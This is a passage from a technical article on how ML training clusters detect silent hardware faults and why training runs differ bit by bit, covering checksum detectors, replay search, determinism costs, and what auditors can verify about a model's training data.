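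The classical formula for the threshold doesn't work here either. It multiplies the number of products in each sum by the format's relative rounding error, and is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, the result is 0.0005 in a 32-bit format, which is within the limit, but 32 in bfloat16 (Khosla, 2026, *Calibrating the Checksum*).

Khosla instead measured about 80 million row checks from healthy multiplications on one GPU and set a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. Khosla then flipped single bits in the bfloat16 results. The checksum caught 76% of flips in the exponent and 78% of flips in the sign, but only 5% of flips in the upper part of the mantissa. It caught none of 600 cases with flips in the lowest three bits, even with four flips at once.

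This pattern is awkward because exponent flips were the rarest in NVIDIA's simulation. Values replaced with zero, which were very common there, would probably be harder to catch than sign flips, because zeroing a number changes it half as much as reversing its sign. The flips the checksum misses do little harm to a model, but they matter to an auditor who compares hashes.

Real faults were harder to catch than Khosla's artificial ones. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their 15 faulty nodes, using a 32-bit format to avoid the rounding problem, and the checksums missed the corruption on 14 of them. Most of the errors were too small to detect compared with the rest of the matrix.

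ByteDance's detector, Aegis, gets better results by taking the checksum before the results are rounded to 16 bits. The matrix units in modern GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits, and they round only when they store the result. In 32 bits, neighbouring numbers around 300 are about 0.00003 apart, so summing each row at that stage leaves far less rounding noise to mask an error. Lei and colleagues injected errors the size of a typical 32-bit checksum difference and caught nearly all of them. Checksums taken from the rounded results matched that rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger, and they never located a faulty GPU in production.

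### Sensing first, verifying later

A large checksum difference may come from rounding alone, so Aegis doesn't immediately report a fault. While training continues, a sensor flags any difference above a threshold, which rises after an alarm and falls again after a quiet period. For most multiplications, Aegis then saves only the row of A with the largest difference and the matching row of C, because B consists of model weights that stay in memory.

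Later, a verifier repeats the flagged calculation and compares the result with the saved row bit by bit. Rounding comes out the same both times, so a false alarm gives an exact match, while an intermittent fault usually doesn't. The verifier mostly runs while a GPU is waiting for another pipeline stage, which keeps the overhead down.

Aegis also detects faults by comparing results that training computes twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them in the backward pass. Aegis condenses each version into a short fingerprint, and a mismatch means there was an error. It needs to check only the last operation in a repeated chain, because an earlier error normally carries through to the end.

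This comparison found 12 of ByteDance's 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. The comparison covers more kinds of operation than the checksums, which ByteDance ran on only a sample of multiplications. With sampling, Aegis slowed production jobs on around 10,000 GPUs by 0.86%. In smaller tests with fuller coverage, the average slowdown was up to 2.35%.

Comparing a GPU with itself misses any fault that produces the same error both times. The verifier seems to have this problem too, since it relies on weights in the same GPU's memory. All of the incidents Aegis found were intermittent, but that may be partly because intermittent faults are the ones it can detect.

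ByteDance looked for missed faults by periodically repeating whole training tasks and by investigating crashes. It found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that Aegis doesn't check. Aegis therefore caught thirteen GPUs and missed one, which would be a recall of 93% if we count only the faults that somebody found. Aegis also caught all eight machines in the comparison with the vendor's diagnostics when given ten training runs on each. This is weak evidence of high recall, since Aegis seems to have discovered at least some of those machines in the first place.

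Aegis also issues warnings that cannot always be confirmed as hardware faults. It does so when one GPU's checksum difference is far larger than those of other GPUs doing the same operation. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce. Six came from a single GPU over a month, and no offline tool ever reproduced its fault. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common. One of Aegis's alarms was caused by a software bug that made a program write to the wrong part of memory.

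### Comparing copies of the model

Data parallelism provides another set of duplicates, because every copy of the model should have the same weights after each update. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, which trains coding models, describes periodically hashing the weights and comparing the hashes across copies. Poolside identified a machine that had produced enormous gradients. The same machine had been used in earlier runs, where the symptoms were subtle because values in the model were smaller.

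The hashes can differ only if something goes wrong after all-reduce, for example when one copy miscalculates its update, so they can't reveal a bad gradient that all-reduce has already spread to every copy. Poolside also found that several mismatches weren't caused by bad chips. Some came from nondeterminism in the optimizer, and another from checkpointing software that left one copy with more precise settings than the rest.

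### Repeating suspicious steps

A trainer who suspects a fault can check by running the step again. On earlier large runs, Google sometimes needed many hours to find a faulty machine, and then had to redo every step the machine might have corrupted. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster method. When a step has suspicious metrics, the system immediately repeats it and compares checksums of the intermediate results on each chip. If a chip's checksum differs the second time, the system removes that chip from the job, usually within a few minutes of its first errors.

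Google repeated about 0.25% of steps, and hardware corruption caused 6% of those repeats, or about one step in 6,700. This figure excludes corruption that didn't disturb the metrics enough to trigger a repeat. Altenbernd and colleagues tested a similar approach on models of up to 1.3 billion weights and found that recomputing the latest step largely prevented the damage. But the size of a disturbance is an imperfect guide to its harm. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of how such errors develop, notes that some fade as training continues while others bias later updates.

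When the chips' own checksums miss a fault, the trainer has to search the cluster for it. ByteDance's ByteRobust system does this by grouping the machines in two ways. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. ByteRobust first forms six groups of four consecutive machines and replays the job on each group. If the group with machines 12 to 15 goes wrong, the fault is in one of those four. ByteRobust then regroups the machines by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six, and replays the job again. If the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong, the faulty machine must be 13, the only one in both groups.

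The groups keep the original tensor and pipeline layout, with fewer copies of the model and fewer layers. ByteRobust tries this only after standard tests, a simple restart and reverting to older code have failed. It was needed for 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs.

The search works only if the fault appears in both rounds. A fault that appears in one replay out of ten will appear in both rounds only one time in a hundred. Zheng and colleagues estimate that for a fault that appears in one replay out of 10,000, finding the faulty GPU this way would take about as much compute as training three complete models.

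Their own system, SDCHunter, also starts when engineers notice something odd, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash. It works in two phases:

1. SDCHunter splits the copies of the model into two halves, gives both halves the same batches, and replays fewer than 100 steps from a checkpoint. It hashes the numbers that pass between pipeline stages. If the halves disagree, a third set of healthy machines can break the tie. Engineers remove the suspect group and training resumes, usually within an hour.
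2. Away from the live job, SDCHunter replays the bad step on the suspect group and on a healthy one. It compares hashes of all the intermediate results, layer by layer, to find the first one that differs and the GPU that produced it. Engineers then replay the workload many times on that GPU to confirm the fault.

The split into phases saves a lot of time. In ByteDance's tests, hashing every kernel's output made training nearly eight times slower, while hashing only what passes between machines added about 4% to training time.

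SDCHunter has identified 40 defective GPUs in production. In a test with injected errors, it caught 91% of the errors, after three steps on average, while monitoring the loss caught 16%, after 127 steps. SDCHunter's weakness is that in production it investigates only faults that engineers have already noticed in some form.

### Checks inside the chip

Google has moved some fault detection into hardware. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes two additions to Ironwood, the company's 2025 training chip. One is a built-in self-test for the matrix unit, which runs test patterns in the factory, before deployment and during the chip's working life.

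The other addition checks the vector unit, which handles most operations other than matrix multiplication. Each Ironwood instruction has slots for several operations, and some are usually empty. The chip picks operations at random and repeats them in the empty slots, so the check doesn't slow training down. It also repeats them on a neighbouring set of circuits, so it can catch a circuit that always makes the same mistake. A GPU can't catch such a circuit by repeating its own work. Jouppi and colleagues report that this check has found defective units that every other screening method missed, but don't say how many. Matrix multiplications get the self-test but not the random repeats.

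### Why trainers want repeatable runs

Nearly all the methods that can confirm a fault rely on run-to-run determinism. If a healthy GPU can produce different results for the same calculation, a mismatch doesn't prove that the GPU is faulty. Lei and colleagues require any calculation that Aegis protects to be deterministic. When Zheng and colleagues replayed a job on a cluster of a different size, the loss changed more than it did with a faulty GPU.

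ByteDance keeps its deterministic settings on throughout production training, because a replay with different kernels might not trigger the fault. Zheng and colleagues report that this cut debugging time by 70%, with almost no loss of speed. Jouppi and colleagues list strict repeatability among the requirements for Google's training systems. Poolside replaced the optimizer kernels that gave varying results.

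Several large trainers already want run-to-run determinism for their own reasons, which helps auditors who ask for it. But they want it on their own kind of cluster, with the tensor and pipeline layout unchanged. They have much less reason to pursue layout invariance or cross-hardware reproducibility.

### What an auditor can learn from a detector's log

A confirmed entry in a detector's log shows the auditor which step, GPU and operation went wrong. If the trainer redid the affected steps, a replay of the final record should match. Otherwise, the auditor should expect a mismatch in that segment and knows where to look for its source.

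If the trainer publishes commitments to the log during the run, it can't invent a fault after learning which segments the auditor will replay. A dishonest trainer could still plan ahead and log a fake fault in the segment with the undeclared data. Saved inputs and outputs are only a partial defence. The auditor can use them to repeat the multiplication and confirm that the recorded answer is wrong, but not to tell whether a chip produced that answer or a person wrote it in.

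An auditor can conclude little from an empty log without knowing which operations the detector covered, how often it sampled them and how large an error had to be to set off an alarm. The trainer could also inject errors to measure how many the detector catches, but the result would apply only to similar errors.

Running two detectors on the same cluster would give a rough estimate of how many faulty GPUs both missed. If each found ten and five were on both lists, the second detector caught half of what the first one found, which suggests that its ten are about half of the total. There would then be about 20 faulty GPUs, including about five that neither detector found. This assumes the detectors work independently, which they probably don't. Both will find the GPUs that fail often and miss the ones that fail once a month, so the number missed is probably more than five.

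## Why do two fault-free runs of the same code give different models?

Healthy chips round almost every number they calculate, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers. On a large cluster, that order can change between runs of the same code. The differences start in the last digit of a few numbers, but training magnifies them. Two runs that differ only in the order of addition can end up almost as far apart as two runs with different random seeds.

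### Why the order of addition matters

In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 should give 257, which is halfway between the two. The chip rounds a tie to the number whose last stored binary digit is 0, which here is 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because each sum is rounded back to 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

GPUs usually add up products in 32 bits, which makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't remove them. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so a 1 is lost to rounding when added to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) instead of to 256. In an example from Rhyner and colleagues, the partial sums are 2²⁴ + 1 and −2²⁴, so the correct total is 1. If two GPUs hold these sums and the first rounds its sum to 32 bits before sending it, it sends 2²⁴ and the total is 0.

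A chip that adds a and b generally gets (a + b)(1 + δ), where the relative error δ is at most about 0.4% in bfloat16 and 0.000006% in 32 bits. The size of δ depends on how far the exact sum is from the nearest number the format can store. Summing 4,096 numbers takes 4,095 additions, each of which can introduce an error. Adding the numbers in a different order changes the intermediate sums, and therefore the errors, but usually doesn't make the result more or less accurate.

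Chips add numbers in varying orders because always adding them one at a time would be slow. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, takes three rounds. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) draws every such sum as a tree, whose shape depends on how many threads share the work and how many numbers each thread holds. Programmers and compilers choose those settings for speed, but the settings also determine the rounding errors.

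### What can change between identical runs

Some causes can make a run differ from an exact repeat on the same machines with the same software.

The best-known cause is atomic addition, an operation that lets many threads add to one number in memory without overwriting each other. The threads add in the order they arrive. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that this order is effectively random because it depends on which threads are waiting for memory, what is in the cache, and how hot the chip is.

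Cankaya looked for this effect in the software that runs trained language models, and found it only in certain kernels for models with compressed weights. One compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave identical results every time with one kernel but different results with another, whose source code contained atomic additions. Everything else tested gave identical results without any special settings.

Training is more exposed because, as Rhyner and colleagues point out, atomic additions are common in the backward pass of attention. Another example is scatter-add, which adds a list of values to chosen positions in an array, sometimes several to the same position. When Zheng and colleagues repeated one scatter-add on the same inputs, the results varied by up to about 0.003 on either side of their average. The results were identical when the additions were done in a fixed order.

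Autotuning is a less obvious cause. Software often has many kernels for the same operation, and an autotuner times them on the machine and keeps the fastest. If two kernels are almost equally fast, a little background activity can change which one it picks, and the two may add numbers in different orders. Yang and colleagues note that an autotuner can search hundreds of candidates but cannot determine which of them agree bit for bit.

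The network can also change the order in which gradients are added. In all-reduce, the communication library sets which GPUs combine their gradients first. Zheng and colleagues found that a failed network card or a drop in bandwidth can make the library switch to another algorithm or spread the traffic differently. The trainer may never notice, because the job continues with the same code, settings and GPUs.

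Apart from rounding, two runs can differ because they use different random numbers. These numbers determine the starting weights, the order of the data and, in models that use dropout, which parts of the network are switched off at each step. A generator that starts from the same seed gives the same sequence, so these choices repeat exactly if the trainer restores both the seed and the generator's position. They may not repeat if several processes share one generator and draw from it in an order that depends on timing.

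### What changes only with the setup

Other causes give the same bits in every repeat, until somebody changes the software, the layout or the chips.

A GPU often splits a long sum into pieces, works on them at the same time, and combines the results in a fixed order. The library chooses the number of pieces from the sizes of the matrices, so changing the batch size can change the split, as can a new version of the library. Cankaya found that major updates changed the model's internal values by 1–5%, while one minor update changed nothing. According to Yang and colleagues, a new driver can also have an effect, because the driver sometimes does the last stage of compiling a program.

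Changing the number of chips changes where data and tensor parallelism split a sum. It may also change how the software groups gradients before sending them, and which random numbers each chip draws. Pipeline parallelism mostly doesn't affect the results, because the chips pass on finished results instead of adding partial ones. Cankaya ran one model on one, two and four GPUs, dividing its layers among them, and got identical outputs.

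Two GPUs of the same model normally give identical results. Cankaya compared A100s rented from two cloud companies and found no difference. Different models often give different results, because the order in which a matrix unit adds products is partly built into its circuits. The A100's unit adds eight products to a running total at once, aligning them in a 26-bit window and dropping any bits that don't fit. Other chips use different window widths or add a different number of products at a time. Chips also use built-in tables to approximate functions such as exponentials, and the last digits of the results vary between generations. Using the same order of addition on two chip models is therefore not enough to get the same bits.

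A fused multiply-add instruction calculates a × b + c and rounds once, at the end. Separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. For example, with three significant decimal digits, separate instructions round 1.01 × 1.01 from 1.0201 to 1.02, so subtracting 1.02 gives 0. The fused instruction subtracts 1.02 from 1.0201 and gives 0.0001. The compiler usually decides whether to fuse, so the result may change with the compiler or its settings.

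Subnormal numbers are those too close to zero for the format's normal representation. In both bfloat16 and the usual 32-bit format, they are nonzero numbers with magnitudes below about 10⁻³⁸. Some chips and compiler settings handle them properly, and others replace them with zero to save time.

| Cause | Can differ between exact repeats? | Can also change with |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Yes | Kernel, chip model |
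| Autotuning | Yes, unless the software reuses a saved choice | Matrix sizes, library, chip model |
| All-reduce order | Yes, after a network fault | Number of chips, network layout |
| Random numbers | Only if the trainer doesn't restore the generators | Number of chips |
| Splitting a sum within one chip | No | Batch size, library version, chip model |
| Splitting a sum among chips | No | Number of chips, layout |
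| Fused multiply-add | No | Compiler, library |
| Subnormal numbers | No | Compiler settings, chip model |
| Circuits in the matrix unit | No | Chip model |

An auditor needs to know which of these caused a mismatch. With a good record of the setup and access to the same kind of machines, the auditor can recreate every cause with a "no" in the middle column. Nobody can recreate the order in which threads arrived during the original run, and training software doesn't normally record it.

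### How big the differences are

The differences in a single operation are tiny. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) measured a difference of 0.003% for one operation in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks.

Small numerical differences between runs become large enough to see in the loss over many operations and steps. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job for 100 steps on five different network topologies (arrangements of the connections between machines). The losses differed by up to about 0.01, although no chip was faulty and nobody had changed the training configuration.

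Changing the number of GPUs had a much larger effect. When the same researchers moved a job from 64 healthy GPUs to 128, the loss changed by around 1 at some steps, which was more than the effect of a defective GPU among the 64 and about a hundred times the effect of topology. The change seems too large to come from rounding alone in so few steps. Zheng and colleagues explain that the training software chooses different parallel strategies and kernels at different scales, and the larger job may also have grouped its data differently.

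This result is a problem for auditors, who will rarely have as many GPUs as the trainer. If an auditor replays a segment on fewer GPUs and checks only the loss, the change in GPU count can hide the effect of a faulty chip, and presumably also that of a small change in the training data.

Lower precision makes runs differ more. MXFP4 stores each number in four bits, which allows only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. When Rhyner and colleagues split Qwen3-8B-Base across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its output tokens changed under MXFP4 as under bfloat16.

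Coarse rounding is probably one reason. A value of 4.99 rounds to 4 and 5.01 rounds to 6, so a tiny difference from an earlier calculation can become a 50% jump. The layout can also affect the scales, because software that forms blocks separately on each GPU will group different numbers together when the split across GPUs changes.

Rhyner and colleagues then trained the same model for 200 steps in MXFP4, moving it to a new layout every 40 steps. The loss matched that of an uninterrupted run exactly until the first move, then differed for the rest of the run, by up to 4.2% on web text and 3.0% on computer code. Another run, which stopped and resumed at the same points without changing layout, matched the uninterrupted run throughout, so checkpointing did not cause the difference.

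The gap between chips from different makers was even larger. On an AMD GPU and an NVIDIA GPU, each using its maker's own matrix multiplication, the losses already differed at the first step. The typical difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest were 13% and 20%. Each step used only 4,096 tokens, less than a hundredth of the batch in the GPT-2 example, so these figures probably exaggerate what a large run would show. But the comparison isolates the cause quite well, because the two GPUs used the same numerical definitions for everything except matrix multiplication and attention.

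In Cankaya's rough ranking of what matters when running a finished model, the number format has the largest effect, followed by the attention kernel and then the model of chip. Batch size and the tensor-parallel split rank lower. The order may differ in training, which also has a backward pass and builds each step on the last.

### How a last-digit difference grows

Suppose two runs use the same data and settings, but their weights differ by a small amount δ. With the simplest optimizer, each step subtracts the gradient multiplied by the learning rate η. The two gradients differ by about Hδ, where H is a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After one step, the difference between the runs is therefore about

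δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves δ unchanged.

The shape of the loss determines whether the difference between the two runs grows or shrinks from δ. If we think of the loss as the height of a landscape, two runs in a gently curved valley roll towards the same bottom, and the difference shrinks. On top of a ridge, they roll apart. They also move apart in a valley so steep that each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last.

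If the difference grew by 1% per step, it would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. A difference in the last digit of a 32-bit weight, roughly one part in ten million, would grow to about 0.2% of the weight. In practice the growth rate varies between steps and between directions, and the difference can't keep growing like this forever.

Summers and Dinneen showed that a tiny change to one weight is enough to make two training runs produce different models. They trained a 14-layer image classifier with every source of randomness fixed, then trained it again after changing one weight by the smallest possible amount, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the data, the two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, it had shrunk to about 0.1 points, with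 both models at around 90% accuracy, but the models were still different.

Numerical noise on GPUs constantly introduces small differences between runs. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes an experiment in which repeated runs on CPUs gave identical predictions once all the random choices were fixed. On GPUs, the weights diverged within 100 steps, and the finished models disagreed on a significant share of their predictions.

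The timing of the change seems to matter, although the evidence is mixed. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that even extremely small changes early in training reliably sent otherwise identical runs towards different solutions, and that this effect faded quickly as training went on. But when Summers and Dinneen kept their runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and then introduced noise, the final accuracy varied nearly as much as with noise from the start.

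These findings may be compatible. A single small change at pass 50 is different from noise that continues for another 450 passes. The two groups also measured different things. Kwok and colleagues looked mainly at the distance between the models and whether the loss rises between them, while Summers and Dinneen looked at the spread in accuracy.

### How far apart the finished models are

Researchers first measured this on image classifiers small enough to train hundreds of times. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models for each source of randomness, holding the others fixed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, 0.22 when only cuDNN's numerical noise varied, and 0.26 when everything varied at once.

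Individual predictions showed the same pattern. Two models with different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test images, and two that differed only by numerical noise disagreed on 10.5%. Changing one weight by one bit had nearly as much effect as all the other sources of variation together. Summers and Dinneen conclude that training is unstable, so any change to the weights leads to about the same amount of variation.

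In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues separated numerical noise from deliberate randomness, usually training ten models per setting. Numerical noise alone changed fewer predictions and left the weights closer together than deliberate randomness did, but its effect was still substantial. They tested several GPU models and network designs, and the amount of noise depended heavily on the network design. They also note that Google designed its TPUs to compute deterministically, so this source of noise should mostly be absent on those chips.

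Most of the variation between runs did not show in overall accuracy. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, averaged 76.60% accuracy with numerical noise alone and 76.58% with all kinds of noise, but accuracy on single categories varied much more. On a set of celebrity portraits, the results varied most for men and older people, the groups with the fewest examples of the feature that the model was learning to detect.

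*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* shows that in standard image training, much of the variation in test scores between runs comes from which images are in the test set. Run A may score higher than run B on one set of 10,000 images and lower on the next, with hardly any difference between them on average. This is reassuring for anyone who wants a model of a certain quality, but it doesn't help an auditor determine whether two sets of weights came from the same data, because the models still give different outputs for the same inputs.

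Language models behave similarly, although nobody trains the largest ones several times to check. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes such repeats as too expensive and suggests using the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run instead.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of smaller models. It covers five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. It adds nine runs to the existing one at each size, with new seeds for the starting weights and the data, for a total of 50 runs of 143,000 steps each.

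Models of the same size generally had consistent average scores, but their individual answers were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa settled at around 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 62% of them.

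In two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million weights, the loss spiked and the final scores were unusually low, although these runs used the same code and documents as the others. Statistics of their weights had begun to look abnormal long before the scores fell. None of the 40 runs of smaller models failed this way. With only five sizes, it's hard to tell whether larger models are more prone to such failures or whether these two were bad luck.

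Other recent measurements mostly show small differences in the overall result:

- In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects simply added up as independent errors, the last figure would be about 0.0105. This fits the idea that one source of variation is enough, but with five runs per setting it's weak evidence.
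- *ReScraper* (2026) reports an average benchmark score of 0.154 over five runs of a model with 400 million weights, with a standard deviation of 0.004.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds.

Averaging over many benchmarks may hide differences between runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights and finds large differences in accuracy on several benchmarks, even with the data order fixed. The seed can also determine whether training works. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only by seed diverged. On clean text, no run diverged with any of 20 seeds, so the seed probably matters this much only when training is already close to unstable.

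All of these language-model studies changed the seed on purpose. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, also tested keeping the seed the same. They twice retrained a one-billion-weight model from DataDecide, an open set of models trained on different collections of text. Both runs used the original code, data and seed, and their starting weights matched the original's bit for bit. The two runs also used the same hardware and software as each other, so only numerical noise could make them differ.

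Chang and colleagues gave all the models the same safety training and measured how often each one refused each of about 3,200 harmful requests. They calculated how closely the refusal rates matched between models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Two copies of the same pre-trained model, given the safety examples in different orders, scored 0.98 on average, while two models trained on the same data with different seeds scored 0.81.

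Although the reruns used the same seed, numerical noise over 100 billion tokens of training made them differ from the original, and from each other, almost as much as models with different seeds did. Chang and colleagues reran only one model and compared only one kind of behaviour, so the result needs confirming on other models and behaviours. But it agrees with what Summers and Dinneen found on image classifiers five years earlier.

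### What an open release can claim

Some projects release their training code, and either the training data or instructions for rebuilding it, along with their weights. Examples are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI; OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI; Marin, an open project that began at Stanford; and Apertus, from a group of Swiss universities. An outsider can search the data, study how it shaped the model, and train another model in the same way.

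Pythia's documentation is unusually complete. Each original run comes with 154 checkpoints, starting with the untrained weights, and the data has a fixed order. The order matters because Pythia's software shuffles the documents before packing them into training sequences, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order.

Van der Wal and colleagues' results suggest that anyone who follows Pythia's recipe will probably get a model about as good as the original. However, two of their ten runs at the largest size did noticeably worse. Someone who rebuilt the model honestly and got a similar result might wrongly conclude that the recipe was incomplete.

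A developer may also claim that the released weights came from the published data and code. An outsider can't usefully test this by retraining the model, because the new weights would differ from the released ones whether or not the developer had secretly added documents.

Comparing behaviour doesn't help much either. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the same data with different seeds matched at 0.81. Models that also differed in their data recipe (how the text was sourced, filtered or mixed) matched at 0.78. A new recipe makes so little difference on this measure that a few hundred undeclared documents are very unlikely to show up. Other measures, such as a model's overall refusal rate, are more sensitive to the data, but the seed affects those too.

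Behaviour is much better at showing which run a model came from. Chang and colleagues could tell which of 75 pre-training runs each model came from by its pattern of refusals. An auditor could use a similar test to check that a company's product is based on a particular open model, but the test wouldn't show what that open model was trained on.

Hatta notes that even a release with all 17 components of the Model Openness Framework can't guarantee that someone who rebuilds the model will get identical weights. The framework is a grading scheme from the Linux Foundation, and its highest grade requires the raw data, intermediate checkpoints and log files.

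To allow an exact check, a developer would also have to record the layout, chip model, library versions and kernel choices, restore every random-number generator, and avoid atomic additions or force them into a fixed order. Much of this has to happen during the original run, as it did for OPEN-1B. If a finished model was trained with additions in a random order that nobody recorded, the developer can't make them repeatable by publishing more files now.

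## Can training be made repeatable to the last bit, and at what cost?

Repeated training runs on the same cluster can already produce identical bits, and the best-tuned systems lose at most 2% of their speed. Getting the same bits with a different layout or another manufacturer's chips is much harder. The most complete method so far has achieved both, but only for 200 steps on up to four GPUs.

### Repeating a run on the same cluster

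Run-to-run determinism starts with fixing the random seeds, which AMD treats as a separate step that adds little overhead. Seeds don't control rounding, so the trainer also has to fix the kernels, the order of additions within each GPU, and the order in which GPUs combine their results.

The trainer can make kernels repeatable mostly by changing settings, turning off autotuning and avoiding kernels whose atomic additions can happen in any order. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode that substitutes repeatable operations and stops with an error where it has none. Yang and colleagues note that PyTorch limits its guarantee to one release on one platform, so an auditor would need the same release.

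A common choice for communication is a ring all-reduce, in which the GPUs form a circle and pass partial sums around it. Each GPU adds its own share, so the order of addition depends only on their positions. AMD's deterministic mode uses a ring, and so do the settings in vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *bridge.recipes.utils.determinism_utils*, a module that applies deterministic settings to its Megatron training software, also turns off the overlap between tensor-parallel communication and calculation, so the GPUs may spend more time waiting.

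Most of the arithmetic can be made repeatable with little loss of speed. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DASH* that large training batches give a GPU plenty of separate outputs to work on, so it rarely needs to split a single sum in a matrix multiplication. Normalisation and the forward pass of attention usually keep each sum within one block of threads, which adds in a fixed order.

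Unlike other operations, the backward pass of attention can slow down considerably when made repeatable. Attention compares a query from each token with keys from other tokens, and the gradient for a query sums contributions from every block of keys. Different GPU processors handle different blocks, and each normally adds its contribution as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition can vary between runs. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, has a deterministic mode that makes the processors add in a fixed order, which lowers the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%.

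Qiang and colleagues found that the loss comes from a poor schedule, not from the fixed order itself. Suppose four processors all start on query block 0. Processor 3 can't add its share until the other three have added theirs. DASH staggers the work, so that processor 0 goes through the blocks in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, processor 1 in the order 1, 2, 3, 0, and so on. The four processors always add to different blocks, so none of them has to wait. Block 0 still receives its shares in the same order every time, from processors 0, 3, 2 and 1.

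Language models usually let a token attend only to earlier tokens, which gives some processors far more work than others, so DASH also pairs long tasks with short ones. In a simplified model with *n* processors and *m* attention heads, each block takes time *c* to compute and *r* to add. The old schedule then takes about *mn*(*c* + *r*), and the best one takes about *m*(*n* + 1)(*c* + *r*)/2, or roughly half as long. Real GPUs have delays that this simplified model leaves out, and on NVIDIA's H800, DASH made the deterministic backward pass at most 1.28 times as fast.

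### Why reported overheads differ so much

Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance found that deterministic settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. Rhyner and colleagues put the overhead at 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core, citing *Scale Bitwise-Deterministic Pretraining with NVIDIA Megatron Core*, an October 2026 post by the company's engineers.

These figures are for whole training steps, while the 37.9% is for a single operation. An operation that loses 37.9% of its throughput takes 1.61 times as long, so if it previously took up 10% of each step, the step becomes about 6% longer. This difference doesn't fully explain ByteDance's figure, because even an operation that took up 1% of the step would add 0.6%. Probably either ByteDance has a faster deterministic kernel or its ordinary runs were already using deterministic attention.

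A general-purpose switch such as PyTorch's deterministic mode can slow training much more than a tuned system does. Rhyner and colleagues timed ordinary and deterministic bfloat16 training on AMD GPUs and compared both with their own method, CertiSum. On larger inputs, CertiSum always took at least 0.81 times as long as ordinary training, but in one case it took only 0.59 times as long as deterministic training, so PyTorch's deterministic mode must have made training take at least a third longer in that case. This may be partly because one of the deterministic versions had to use a different attention kernel.

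Adding numbers in a fixed order can also be fast. Yang and colleagues changed Triton, a language and compiler for GPU kernels, so that it always adds numbers in a balanced tree, first summing pairs of numbers and then pairs of those sums. Of 27 kernels they tested on two NVIDIA GPUs, 19 came within 10% of the speed of the version without a fixed order, and five were faster.

### What exact comparison finds in production

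ByteDance also relies on repeatable runs to find software bugs, using OpGuard, a debugging system by Zhou and colleagues. OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run, often from the same checkpoint. It first runs both for a few steps to find the operations they share, such as an attention block or a normalisation. It then records a 32-bit fingerprint of each one's inputs and outputs, lines up the two records, and reports the first operation where they differ.

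OpGuard fixes the seeds, data order, library kernels and communication order in both runs, but deliberately not the timing of threads in custom code. Correct code should give the same result whatever the timing, so Zhou and colleagues count any remaining difference as a fault.

Engineers have used OpGuard on 20 production failures that simpler methods hadn't resolved. In one, a training run on a thousand GPUs set off an alert after more than 3,000 steps, and experts spent five days failing to find the cause. OpGuard cut the search to about 15 minutes. The cause was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the order in which threads run, and it had been in PyTorch for seven years. It corrupted a few rows of a table when rare patterns of tokens came up, and at the first step where the two runs being compared differed, their losses were only 0.00001 apart.

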